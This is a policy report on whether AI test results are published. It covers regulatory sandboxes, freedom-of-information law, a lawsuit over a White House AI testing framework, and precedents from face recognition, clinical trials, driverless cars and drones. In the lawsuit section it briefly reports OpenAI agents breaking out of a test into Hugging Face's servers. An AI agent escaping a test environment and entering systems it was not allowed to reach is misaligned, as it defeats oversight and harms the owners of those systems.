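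The AI Act does not require a company that only buys a test from one of these facilities to publish anything. If the same test is part of a sandbox project, the rules on exit reports and annual reports apply. The Commission's draft encourages authorities to supervise sandbox projects inside the facilities. Until that becomes common, the start-up could have its referral software tested at a subsidised price without having to tell the public about the 12 missed cases.

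### Utah, Britain and Singapore

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by a 2024 state law, can agree to relax state rules for a company, for example by reducing fines or allowing time to correct a violation. In return, the company must report to the office on agreed terms and tell it immediately about incidents that harm consumers, breach privacy or involve unauthorised use of data. The office reports the programme's findings to legislators each year.

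At least two companies had signed agreements with Utah by January 2026. ElizaChat was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, though doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Other developers would benefit from seeing each case where a doctor disagreed with the software, but state law requires a report to legislators, not publication of individual cases. Utah's work on mental health did lead to public guidance for therapists and a 2025 law on mental health chatbots.

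Texas, whose sandbox law took effect in January 2026, requires more regular reporting. Participants can test for up to 36 months and must report every quarter on performance, steps to reduce risk and user feedback. The state must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, and it reports to its legislature once a year.

Britain's AI Airlock offers makers of medical AI close contact with their regulator, the MHRA, rather than a general exemption from the rules. The MHRA chose five products for the pilot in December 2024 and seven for the second phase in October 2025. It has published programme reports and the case studies that companies drafted. The case studies name a product and describe a test, which makes them more useful than a general statement that medical AI can make mistakes. But the company decides what goes into the draft, and readers cannot check that choice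 without the test records.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot aimed instead to learn how to test applications built on generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the government, ran it with the country's digital regulator in 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants got help with testing and some publicity, but no relief from any rule. They included Changi General Hospital, which had a tool for summarising medical reports.

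| Scheme | Participants | What the public can read | What mostly stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | At least two companies by January 2026 | Announcements, guidance and accounts to legislators | The individual cases behind companies' reports |
| AI Airlock | Five products in the pilot, seven in the second phase | Programme reports and companies' case studies | Product data and full test records |
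| Singapore | 17 organisations and 16 testing firms | A main report and case studies on how they tested | Full test sets, outputs and detailed results |

### Can another team reuse what they publish?

To reuse the record of a failure, another team needs at least the input, the system's output, the correct answer and the version of the system. Knowing how many similar inputs the system handled correctly also helps. For the referral software, that would mean sharing 12 disguised or reconstructed referrals, the priority the software gave each one, the doctor's judgement and the total number of referrals, 4,000.

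By this standard, the three schemes have mainly published lessons and methods. Singapore's main report advises organisations to test for the risks that matter in their own setting, to expect that suitable test data won't exist, and to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. It also recommends care when using one AI model to judge another. The advice is good, and the pilot fed into a draft starter kit for testing such applications, but a team that follows it still has to find its own failures.

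Spain has a similar record. It opened the EU's first AI sandbox before the AI Act required one, selected 12 high-risk systems in April 2025, and later published 16 guides to complying with the Act. The guides can save other companies a lot of legal work, but they are not a list of the 12 systems' errors.

The Airlock's case studies come closest to shared failure data. A manufacturer could copy a test from one of them to look for the same weakness in its own product, even without the original patient records. It would be harder to tell whether its product performed better than the one tested, because that requires the same inputs and scoring.

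Secrecy aside, companies often don't record trials in a form that others could use. Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* that early trials tend to be informal and to vary between teams, which makes their results hard to compare. Working with three Finnish companies, they built a shared platform that keeps each organisation's work separate and stores each experiment's context, approvals and logs as lasting records. Their prototype shows that engineers can build such a system, but getting companies to let each other see their records will be harder.

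Competition between sandboxes could discourage regulators from asking companies to share more. Ahern (2025) warns that differences between national schemes may lead companies to shop around for the most convenient one. If the Dutch authority insisted on publishing error data and the Belgian one did not, a company with offices in both countries might choose Belgium. A common minimum for all EU sandboxes would remove much of the incentive to shop around.

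On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed common principles for all sandboxes, including those outside AI. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) explains that the Commission had proposed them in September as a non-binding recommendation. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), countries should set clear conditions on intellectual property and confidential information before a trial, and the text includes guidance on collecting and analysing results. Because the principles are not binding, a country can still ask companies for very little in order to attract them.

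## When can outsiders force the release of results that a government holds?

An agency that decides not to publish its test results may still have to release them. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, and may sue if the agency refuses. But the Act works poorly for AI test data, because the most useful records are often on a company's servers, and those that an agency does hold often fall under one of the Act's nine exemptions.

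### How a request works

The requester writes to the agency and describes the records. The agency has 20 working days to say whether it will comply, though many agencies take much longer. Someone with an urgent need to inform the public can ask for expedited processing. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release the rest wherever it can reasonably separate the two.

A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then go to court. The judge reviews the decision afresh and the agency must justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explains in a case about a request to the Justice Department. Because the requester cannot argue about records they have not seen, the agency normally supplies a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

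FOIA has no equivalent of controlled access. If an agency must release a transcript to a university, it must also release it to a rival company or a hacker who asks. This makes officials more cautious than they might be if they were sharing it only with a researcher they know.

### Records the agency does not hold

The Act covers only "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an agency must have created or obtained a record, and must control it when the request arrives. The agency does not have to create records or collect them from a company. As in *Forsham*, a researcher can therefore request an agency's summary of a test, but not transcripts that never left the developer's servers.

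A contractor's files sometimes count as agency records under FOIA. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), a federal appeals court treated survey data on a contractor's premises as agency records because the department had closely supervised the work and planned to take the data when the work ended. Pilots under the General Services Administration's new AI clause look somewhat similar, since the vendor holds prompts and replies that belong to the government. A requester would have a decent argument that FOIA covers them, provided the vendor has not deleted them.

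### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a "person", which includes a company. For 45 years, when companies had to submit information, courts generally considered it confidential only if its release would probably cause the companies substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

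The Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received from food stamps each year. A trial judge ordered release. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case and won. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information given without such an assurance also qualifies. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

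The Supreme Court's 2019 decision in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media makes AI test data harder to obtain. Before it, a researcher could argue that releasing a transcript of a flaw would not help the developer's competitors once the flaw was fixed. That argument now carries much less weight if the developer has kept the transcript private and the agency promised confidentiality. A 2016 amendment to FOIA still requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, unless another law forbids disclosure.

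The decision also gives agencies a way to keep records open. Under the Justice Department's guidance on *Argus Leader*, Exemption 4 generally does not apply if the agency indicated, when the company submitted the information, that it would publish it.

The exemption also does not cover information the government generated itself. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), an appeals court ordered the release of details of emergency loans to banks, partly because the Federal Reserve had created that information rather than obtained it from the borrowers. By the same reasoning, a score calculated by NIST's staff is easier to obtain than a developer's description of its safety filter. A transcript is harder to classify because it mixes the agency's material with the company's.

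Held-out test sets can be hard for an agency to withhold. Exemption 4 does not protect questions written by the agency's own staff. Since *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), agencies have also lacked a general exemption for internal material that would help people get around a rule or test. To withhold the questions, officials might have to classify them or argue that they are part of the agency's internal deliberations.

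### When the agency wants to publish

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. For business secrets, the Trade Secrets Act removes most of that choice. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many FOIA cases, has read the Act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4. An official therefore needs other legal authority to release such material, such as a valid regulation or the company's consent.

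A company can also sue to stop a release, in what is known as a reverse-FOIA case. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to keep its reports on hiring women and minorities private. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gives a company the right to sue, but that a company can challenge a release as unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify a company and consider its objections before they release information that it marked as confidential.

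The company has an advantage in these cases because judges have good reason to keep records closed while they consider the arguments, even if researchers need them soon. A judge who wrongly delays a release can order it later, but nobody can make published information secret again.

### Classified records and other protected material

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified to protect national security. Courts can review the classification, but they usually give considerable weight to officials' views on the danger of disclosure. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as commercially sensitive results that can be kept secret for five years under a CRADA. Exemption 5 covers certain internal discussions and legal advice, so an agency can often withhold a draft evaluation report even if the final version will be public.

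Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to government departments, including the one that contains UK AISI, and to information that others hold on their behalf. When a department relies on the exemption for commercial interests, it must weigh the public interest in disclosure. A separate exemption covers information that someone else supplied in confidence, if the supplier could successfully sue over its release. Other exemptions cover national security. Anyone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner without paying for a lawsuit.

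The EU's Regulation 1049/2001 gives citizens and residents access to documents held by EU institutions, including the AI Office. Institutions may withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a report on a drug trial because the company had not explained specifically how disclosure would harm it. National authorities that run AI sandboxes follow their own countries' access laws.

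### The suit over the White House testing framework

Protect Democracy's FOIA case concerns the voluntary framework that the White House developed under Executive Order 14409. It tests how much the public can learn about the rules of a government testing programme, but it will not reveal how any model performed.

Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four agencies on 7 August: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The organisation requested the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the programme's legal basis. It also requested the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which the government and AI companies coordinate on software vulnerabilities.

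The cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the group does not want the classified benchmarks or the thresholds that decide which models the framework covers. If the group wins everything it asked for, researchers may learn whether developers must report results and how the government chooses the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model.

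Those rules matter to companies as well as researchers. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. At first, only trusted partners regained access to one of them, Mythos 5, and the government did not disclose their names.

The complaint also argues that secrecy about the government's framework could hinder safety research. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and independent evaluators had published detailed analyses. But the evaluators could not tell whether the framework tests for such behaviour, so they might be duplicating the government's work or missing something the framework requires.

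Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and produce the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. It argued that a later victory would come too late for legislators, investors and evaluators who had decisions to make that autumn. It also argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, because the executive order calls for only the benchmarking process to be classified and the government had already shown the framework to AI companies. According to the complaint, a White House official had told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

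On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also urged the president to release the framework, though it accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold some portions.

The science office's 132 pages arrived by mid-September, with nearly all the substance blacked out. Marcus reports that they revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

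On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. It also reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the cyber office nevertheless refused to produce the key documents. Reed (2026) reported on 1 November, in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, that the office had withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages in a letter dated 30 October and written for all four agencies.

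Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs naming trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

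National security is probably the government's strongest ground for withholding the framework. A judge may hesitate to overrule the letter's warning of "grave damage". The unnamed official's remark to reporters is of limited help to Protect Democracy, because courts generally look for an official, documented disclosure. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, if a senior official approves, so a judge may want to know when they classified this one.

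The government's other grounds look weaker for the framework itself. For Exemption 3, it relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The framework does not obviously qualify, because officials wrote it to describe a testing programme, although parts of it might. Exemption 5 is meant mainly to protect advice and deliberation, but the White House has said the framework is complete. In 2013, a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on development aid, partly because the White House had distributed it widely as policy. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about the framework, which AI companies have already read.

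The government has a better case for withholding the trusted partners' names. It told Protect Democracy that it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and customer lists are a standard example of business information. But the government itself decides whether to clear a particular customer for early access, so it is debatable whether all of this information came from a company.

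The government also maintains that it cannot separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is surprising for a document that sets out a voluntary programme, since headings, definitions and the steps for joining would seem fairly harmless. Bot Mutiny adds that the index describes no record as GOLD EAGLE's participation terms. The government cites the draft executive order as the record on legal authority.

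Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these grounds by 6 November, and there were no reports of one by early December. Outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner (2026) raised these questions, among others, in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

A request for actual test results would probably be harder to win. The executive order promises developers confidentiality and nondisclosure, so a developer that kept its results private could use that promise to meet the *Argus Leader* test. Officials could also cite the classified measurement process as a reason to withhold them.

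### Waymo's suit over its permit file

A California case shows what can happen when an agency is willing to release safety information. In early 2021, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, applied to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its cars on public streets. It marked the application "Confidential Business Information" and marked its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions confidential too.

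In October 2021, the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the file under the California Public Records Act and invited the company to black out its trade secrets. The requester received a heavily redacted version in which Waymo had hidden even some of the DMV's questions, according to GovTech's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, a report from the Los Angeles Times.

Much of the hidden material concerned safety, including how Waymo would handle emergencies, what it would do if a car drove somewhere it should not, and how well its cars could navigate San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills. Waymo also wanted to withhold descriptions of crashes involving its cars.

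The requester challenged the redactions. Waymo agreed to release some of the redacted passages, but the DMV said it would release all of them unless the company got a court order. Waymo sued in January 2022, arguing that competitors would learn how it designed and ran its cars, and that companies would hesitate to invest in California if the state had a record of releasing their secrets.

The legal argument for disclosure was that California treats access to public information as a fundamental right. A company also loses its trade secret privilege if secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice. A member of the public could reasonably have added that people who share the streets with these cars need to know their limits. Crash descriptions seem particularly hard to defend as secrets, since bystanders can see a crash and California has separate crash-reporting rules. An engineer's explanation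 of why the software failed could be easier to defend as a secret.

Nobody made these points in court. The DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose Waymo, and the requester, whose identity was not public, never appeared. In the Superior Court of California's *Order to Show Cause re* (2022), the judge described Waymo's chance of winning as "very high". The judge relied on the company's detailed statements about why it needed each deletion, and noted that there was no evidence of urgency or that waiting would harm the requester.

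On 22 February 2022, the court granted a preliminary injunction that blocked release while the case continued. O'Hagan Meyer notes in *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) that a later ruling could still have found that some of the information was not a trade secret. The requester's absence appears to have been a key factor, according to Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022). The case is therefore weak evidence that robotaxi safety plans are trade secrets, but it does suggest that a researcher who requests company data should be ready to join a lawsuit, because the agency may not defend the release.

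### Terms set before the test

Waymo's confidentiality labels were not enough on their own to win the case, because the judge also wanted reasons. But the DMV had accepted a file full of these labels and did not start separating public from confidential material until someone requested the file. By then, Waymo had a strong incentive to claim that as much as possible was confidential.

A promise of confidentiality made before a federal AI test can matter even more. Suppose two agencies each run 1,000 sessions with an unreleased AI agent and record 30 serious failures. The first agency promised the developer at the start that all test materials would stay confidential. The second told the developer before the test that it would publish the failures after 90 days, leaving out any instructions the developer had identified beforehand as confidential.

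A year later, a researcher asks both agencies for the 30 failures. The first agency warns the developer, which cites the promise and shows that it has kept the transcripts private. The agency will probably refuse to release whatever came from the developer, and would have a good chance of winning in court. It might still have to release its own scores. At the second agency, the developer has little basis for claiming it expected secrecy, and the researcher shouldn't need a FOIA request.

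The developer might reject the second agency's terms and decline the test, and then there would be no transcripts to request. An agency may decide that a confidential test is better than none. But it should promise confidentiality only for the material that needs it, because a later request is unlikely to undo a promise that covers everything.

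## What do public testing programmes in other fields publish?

Developers may stay away from a test if the agency insists on publishing the results. Older US programmes have faced the same risk with face recognition software, medicines, driverless vehicles and drones. Their terms range from prompt publication of named scores to almost no publication.

### Face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, and this programme is the closest parallel to its AI evaluations. The software can perform one-to-one verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. It can also perform one-to-many identification, which searches a collection of photographs for a match, as when police look for a suspect. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of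 the same person.

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), the form for the one-to-many test, sets out its terms in four pages and rules out anonymous entry. NIST publishes all results with the developer's name, and data from the test "becomes the property of FRVT". A developer can withdraw without a public trace only until NIST receives its software, so it cannot quietly pull out after a bad score.

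The developer keeps control of the software itself. It sends an encrypted, ready-to-run library, so NIST does not need the source code. NIST may use the library only for the test and may not share it without written permission. The standard federal contract clause similarly distinguishes a company's private product from new data about how the product performs.

NIST also keeps the photographs secret. They come from government collections, and the 2018 test alone used 26 million mugshots of 12 million people, according to *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, Romine's 2020 testimony to Congress as head of NIST's information technology laboratory. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that NIST supplies no training images and normally accepts one submission from a developer every four months. Each score reveals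 a little about the hidden photographs, so a developer who could submit every day might slowly tune its software to them. If a developer's program tries to contact a server during the test, NIST stops all of that developer's tests.

NIST publishes detailed results from its tests of face recognition algorithms. In 2019 it compared how 189 algorithms from 99 developers performed across demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Most algorithms produced more false positives for women than for men, and more for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, although some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap for Asian faces. Romine told Congress that some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had similar false positive rates across groups. Because NIST names the developers, a police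 force can identify those algorithms.

Named scores also help with ordinary purchases. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's tables in October 2026, reports a test comparing border photographs with pictures from self-service kiosks. (FRTE is the programme's current name.) With the software set to accept one in 100,000 pairs of different people as a match, the best algorithm missed 3.34% of true matches and the median developer's missed 13.17%. If 10,000 honest travellers used the kiosks, the best software would turn away about 334 of them and the median software about 1,317. The airport could not see that difference in a pooled report like UK AISI's.

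Developers still enter the programme even though it names them. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* counted 296 developers in the one-to-one test by September 2022, and NIST's table listed 451 in October 2026. The table keeps one algorithm per developer, so some of the 451 may have stopped submitting years ago. But Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a 2026 update with two first-time entrants and half a dozen returning developers.

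The main reason is probably commercial. Many public and private buyers expect or require a NIST test, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. When a government shutdown suspended the tests in October 2025, vendors who timed product launches to new results lost a source of marketing material, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. A poor score also does limited damage, because the developer can submit a better algorithm four months later and NIST's main results pages favour recent entries.

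The published record has gaps. If software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST asks for a new version and posts no results, though it reserves the right to disclose that slow software failed to finish. In October 2026, it began requiring newcomers to the one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). This saves NIST time, but the one-to-many results will now include fewer of the weakest products.

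*A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) raises three further objections: some vendors never submit, NIST does not test cloud services, and outside experts cannot check the secret photographs for hidden patterns that distort the scores. The researchers tested five cloud services themselves. The lack of cloud testing matters a great deal for AI, because customers reach most leading models through the cloud and a frontier model is far harder for a developer to hand to NIST to run offline than a compact face-matching library.

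The third objection applies to any held-out test set. Face recognition researchers get named scores and a description of the method, but they cannot look through the photographs the software got wrong. The programme is therefore a good precedent for publishing scores but not for releasing transcripts.

AI developers also have little to gain from ranking first in a table of hacking ability, which attackers may find useful, whereas face-matching vendors are glad to rank first for accuracy. NIST's model should transfer more easily to tests of safeguards, reliability and truthfulness, where a good score helps sell the product.

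### Clinical trials

US law requires more of medical researchers than NIST requires of software vendors. Under section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, and regulations that took effect in January 2017, those responsible for certain trials must register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and later post summary results there. The responsible party is usually the sponsor, meaning the company or university that initiates the trial. It posts the results under its own name and cannot withhold them just because they are disappointing.

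The case for such a duty was strong. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) traced 74 trials that companies had registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in medical journals. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded. Scale AI's plan to let developers choose whether to share their test results could mislead a government in the same way.

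The duty covers most later-stage trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates. It excludes phase 1 drug trials (small early tests, mainly of safety and dose), feasibility studies of devices and all observational studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the site held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of them outside the duty.

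Trial sponsors normally have one year to submit results. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* explains that the year starts on the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. If the FDA has not yet approved the product, the sponsor can usually delay for up to two more years. The results are tables showing how many people took part, what happened to them and what side effects they had. They do not include individual patients' records. The nearest AI equivalent would be scores and counts of each kind of failure, without the transcripts.

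Many clinical trial sponsors have missed the legal deadline for reporting results on ClinicalTrials.gov. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *Lancet*, 2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of them (64%), including 1,722 (41%) on time. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018.

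Companies did much better at reporting results in that study than universities and other non-government sponsors, so commercial secrecy cannot fully explain the missing results. A company that sells medicines has a department for regulatory paperwork, while a university team may have moved on to its next grant. Results from AI tests that universities run on public money could easily go unreported for the same reason.

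Some results missing from trial registries are available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, including many with no legal duty to report. Researchers had posted summary results in a registry for 46% of them, but had reported 81% in some form, such as a journal article, within five years. Doctors may be able to tolerate a five-year delay, but an AI model may be replaced several times in a single year.

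Reporting to the registry is even lower where no law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 overdue trials without summary results on the US site, about nine in ten of the trials studied. Only four of the 1,468 appeared to fall under the US law, though the researchers warned that a court ruling in February 2020 had extended the duty to earlier trials and that they had probably missed some violations. The comparison with the *Lancet* figures is rough because the British universities had other places to publish, but it suggests that even a badly enforced legal duty leads to more reporting than a recommendation does.

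Enforcement has been light. The FDA can fine a sponsor thousands of dollars for each day that a violation remains uncorrected, but the agency did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron. A sponsor that posts its results within 30 days of such a notice avoids the daily fines. By 2024 the FDA had sent only a handful of these notices, and there was no public record of a fine.

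Funders can also withhold grant money, a penalty that any agency paying for an AI testbed would have too. Funders have seldom used it. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found late or missing results for 37 of them. NIH had kept giving new grants to researchers who had not reported the results of earlier trials.

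Even so, DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because sponsors must add a trial to the registry near its start, before anyone knows how it will turn out. AI testing lacks this advantage. CAISI has disclosed roughly how many evaluations it has completed, but it has not published a list giving the model, date and purpose of each, so outsiders can tell that most of the reports are missing but not which ones to ask for. Such a list would reveal little about any model's weaknesses, although developers might want CAISI to delay entries for unreleased products.

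### Automated driving grants

A funder can write data sharing into the award instead of relying on a general law. In 2018 Congress set aside $60 million for demonstrations of automated driving, and the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) chose eight grantees in 2019. USDOT says one of the programme's three goals was to share project data with the department and the public throughout each project.

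One applicant told USDOT that companies making automated vehicles were "hesitant to share certain data" and asked whether the department would insist on a data sharing agreement. USDOT's *Automated Vehicles* records that the department said yes. Each applicant had to submit a draft data management plan, and the department required a commitment based on that plan before making the award. The two sides could settle further details afterwards.

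USDOT said it wanted data for safety analysis and rulemaking but had no list of priorities, so it invited applicants to propose what they would share. Applicants competing for several million dollars had a reason to offer a lot of data. But they also knew best which records would show their vehicles failing, and nothing in this approach made them offer those first. The department also risked receiving eight datasets that were hard to combine.

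USDOT's *ADS Demonstration Grants* links to working data portals for three of the eight projects and to code repositories for two more. It lists a fourth portal, for a project on rural roads without detailed maps, as still "in development". It gives only a general project page for the remaining two, in Detroit and in Contra Costa County, California. Some of the projects without a portal may have shared data in other ways.

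The University of Iowa's project is an example of a good outcome. Its team drove an automated vehicle around a 47-mile rural loop in live traffic, in six phases of increasing difficulty that ended with unmarked roads, parking areas and the full route. Passengers rated their own anxiety while wearable sensors recorded their reactions. The vehicle carried cameras, radar, road-weather sensors and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Slides from the university's Driving Safety Research Institute (2024) show a lidar unit covered in ice, a mundane problem that another team would want to know about before winter. The university's plan for handling the data is also public, as USDOT's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America Demonstration Data Management Plan (DMP)*.

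It is much less clear who used the data. The department's account of the programme gives no figures for downloads, users or later studies, and does not name any safety rule that drew on the data. The regulator also receives crash reports from automated vehicles under separate rules, so the grants were never its only source of data. Without a record of reuse, one can say only that grantees made data available, not that the data improved safety.

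These grants resemble a publicly funded AI testbed quite closely, because the funder pays for the work and can set terms before it starts. They are a weaker guide to testing leading companies' products. State agencies, local bodies and universities led most of the projects, and a university studying rural roads has less to lose from openness than a company about to launch a robotaxi service. A commercial partner that objected strongly to sharing could also decline to join an application, and the results would not show its objection.

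### Drone test sites

The drone test sites had the reverse problem, since the regulator received plenty of data but did too little with them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), designated seven sites where companies and public bodies could test drones for uses ranging from inspecting power lines to carrying passengers. Users had made about 15,000 test flights there since 2015, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

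One of the programme's main purposes was to help the FAA decide how drones could safely share the sky with other aircraft. The FAA collected data from the sites but had no plan for analysing it. Officials told GAO's auditors that they intended to use the data more in future. GAO warned that without a plan the agency could miss chances to use the results, for example in writing operating standards.

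The FAA also published little about how the research informed its decisions. Officials said they were wary of releasing more, partly because they had to protect users' proprietary data. But representatives of all seven sites, and most of the users GAO interviewed, wanted more information.

This is limited evidence that participants would share their own data, because a drone company may be eager to read about other people's tests and still refuse to release its own flight logs. GAO also spoke to organisations that had chosen to use the sites under the existing terms. But the finding weakens the common official excuse that participants want secrecy. GAO asked the FAA to publish more about how the programme informed its decisions while protecting proprietary data, and the FAA agreed. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the FAA agreed only in part to the other recommendation, a plan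 for analysing the data.

General Aviation News (2020) lists users' complaints about the sites. The FAA gave little guidance on its research priorities, the process for getting permission for some activities was long and complicated, and the sites struggled to earn enough money to keep going. Those problems are more likely to drive a company away than a short public summary of its tests would be. GAO added that publishing more could attract users, who would then supply the FAA with more data.

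Of the four programmes, the FAA's is the most like an AI sandbox or one of the EU's testing facilities. Private companies test their own products at a government-approved site, and a public body hopes to learn from the tests. An AI regulator could repeat the FAA's mistake by collecting thousands of logs without hiring anyone to read them. Keeping the logs secret would then do more harm, because outside researchers could not do the analysis that the regulator had neglected.

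### Did publication drive participants away?

| | Face recognition | Clinical trials | Automated driving grants | Drone test sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may publish the results** | NIST; developers may use them after release | Sponsors must post them, and may also publish elsewhere | Grantees, under an agreement with the department | The FAA may publish summaries but must protect proprietary data |
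| **Are participants named?** | Always | Yes, in the registry | Yes | The FAA published little about individual tests |
| **How long can results stay private?** | Until NIST finishes its report | One year, or up to three if the product lacks approval | As each agreement provides | No general deadline for release |
| **Did participation suffer?** | No sign of it; the number of developers grew | Hard to tell, because companies need trials to sell medicines | Eight grantees accepted the terms; nobody knows who stayed away | Users complained mainly about permits, guidance and money |

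None of these programmes compared how many developers entered the same test under open and secret terms. The number of developers entering NIST's face recognition tests grew while the whole industry was growing, and it might have grown faster if NIST had allowed anonymous entry. The figures do rule out the claim that companies will never submit products to a government that publishes bad scores under their names.

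Clinical trials are the weakest comparison for judging whether AI developers would keep taking part in testing. A company must give the FDA evidence from trials to sell a new drug in the United States, so it can hardly avoid the reporting law by giving up trials. An AI developer can usually release a model without any government test, so if CAISI copied the one-year deadline without making testing compulsory, a developer could end its voluntary agreement. Clinical trials are better evidence about enforcement, since they show how many organisations will miss a deadline even when the law is clear and they already have the results.

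The automated driving grants provide little evidence about companies that do not need the money. A start-up or a university might accept demanding terms for a few million dollars, but that sum would matter little to the largest AI developers. They might care more about access to government customers. Face recognition vendors accept having scores published under their names largely because buyers ask for them, and a US agency could create a similar incentive by preferring AI products with published results in the relevant tests.

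The number of developers also affects the terms an agency can set. If ten face recognition developers withdrew in protest, NIST would still have hundreds left and its table would remain useful. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so losing one could leave an agency unable to assess a large part of the risk. Each of these companies therefore has more bargaining power than any single face recognition vendor, which is the best reason to doubt that CAISI could simply adopt NIST's older terms for its most sensitive tests. Bargaining power is a much weaker reason for secrecy in routine pilots, where an agency can choose among many suppliers.

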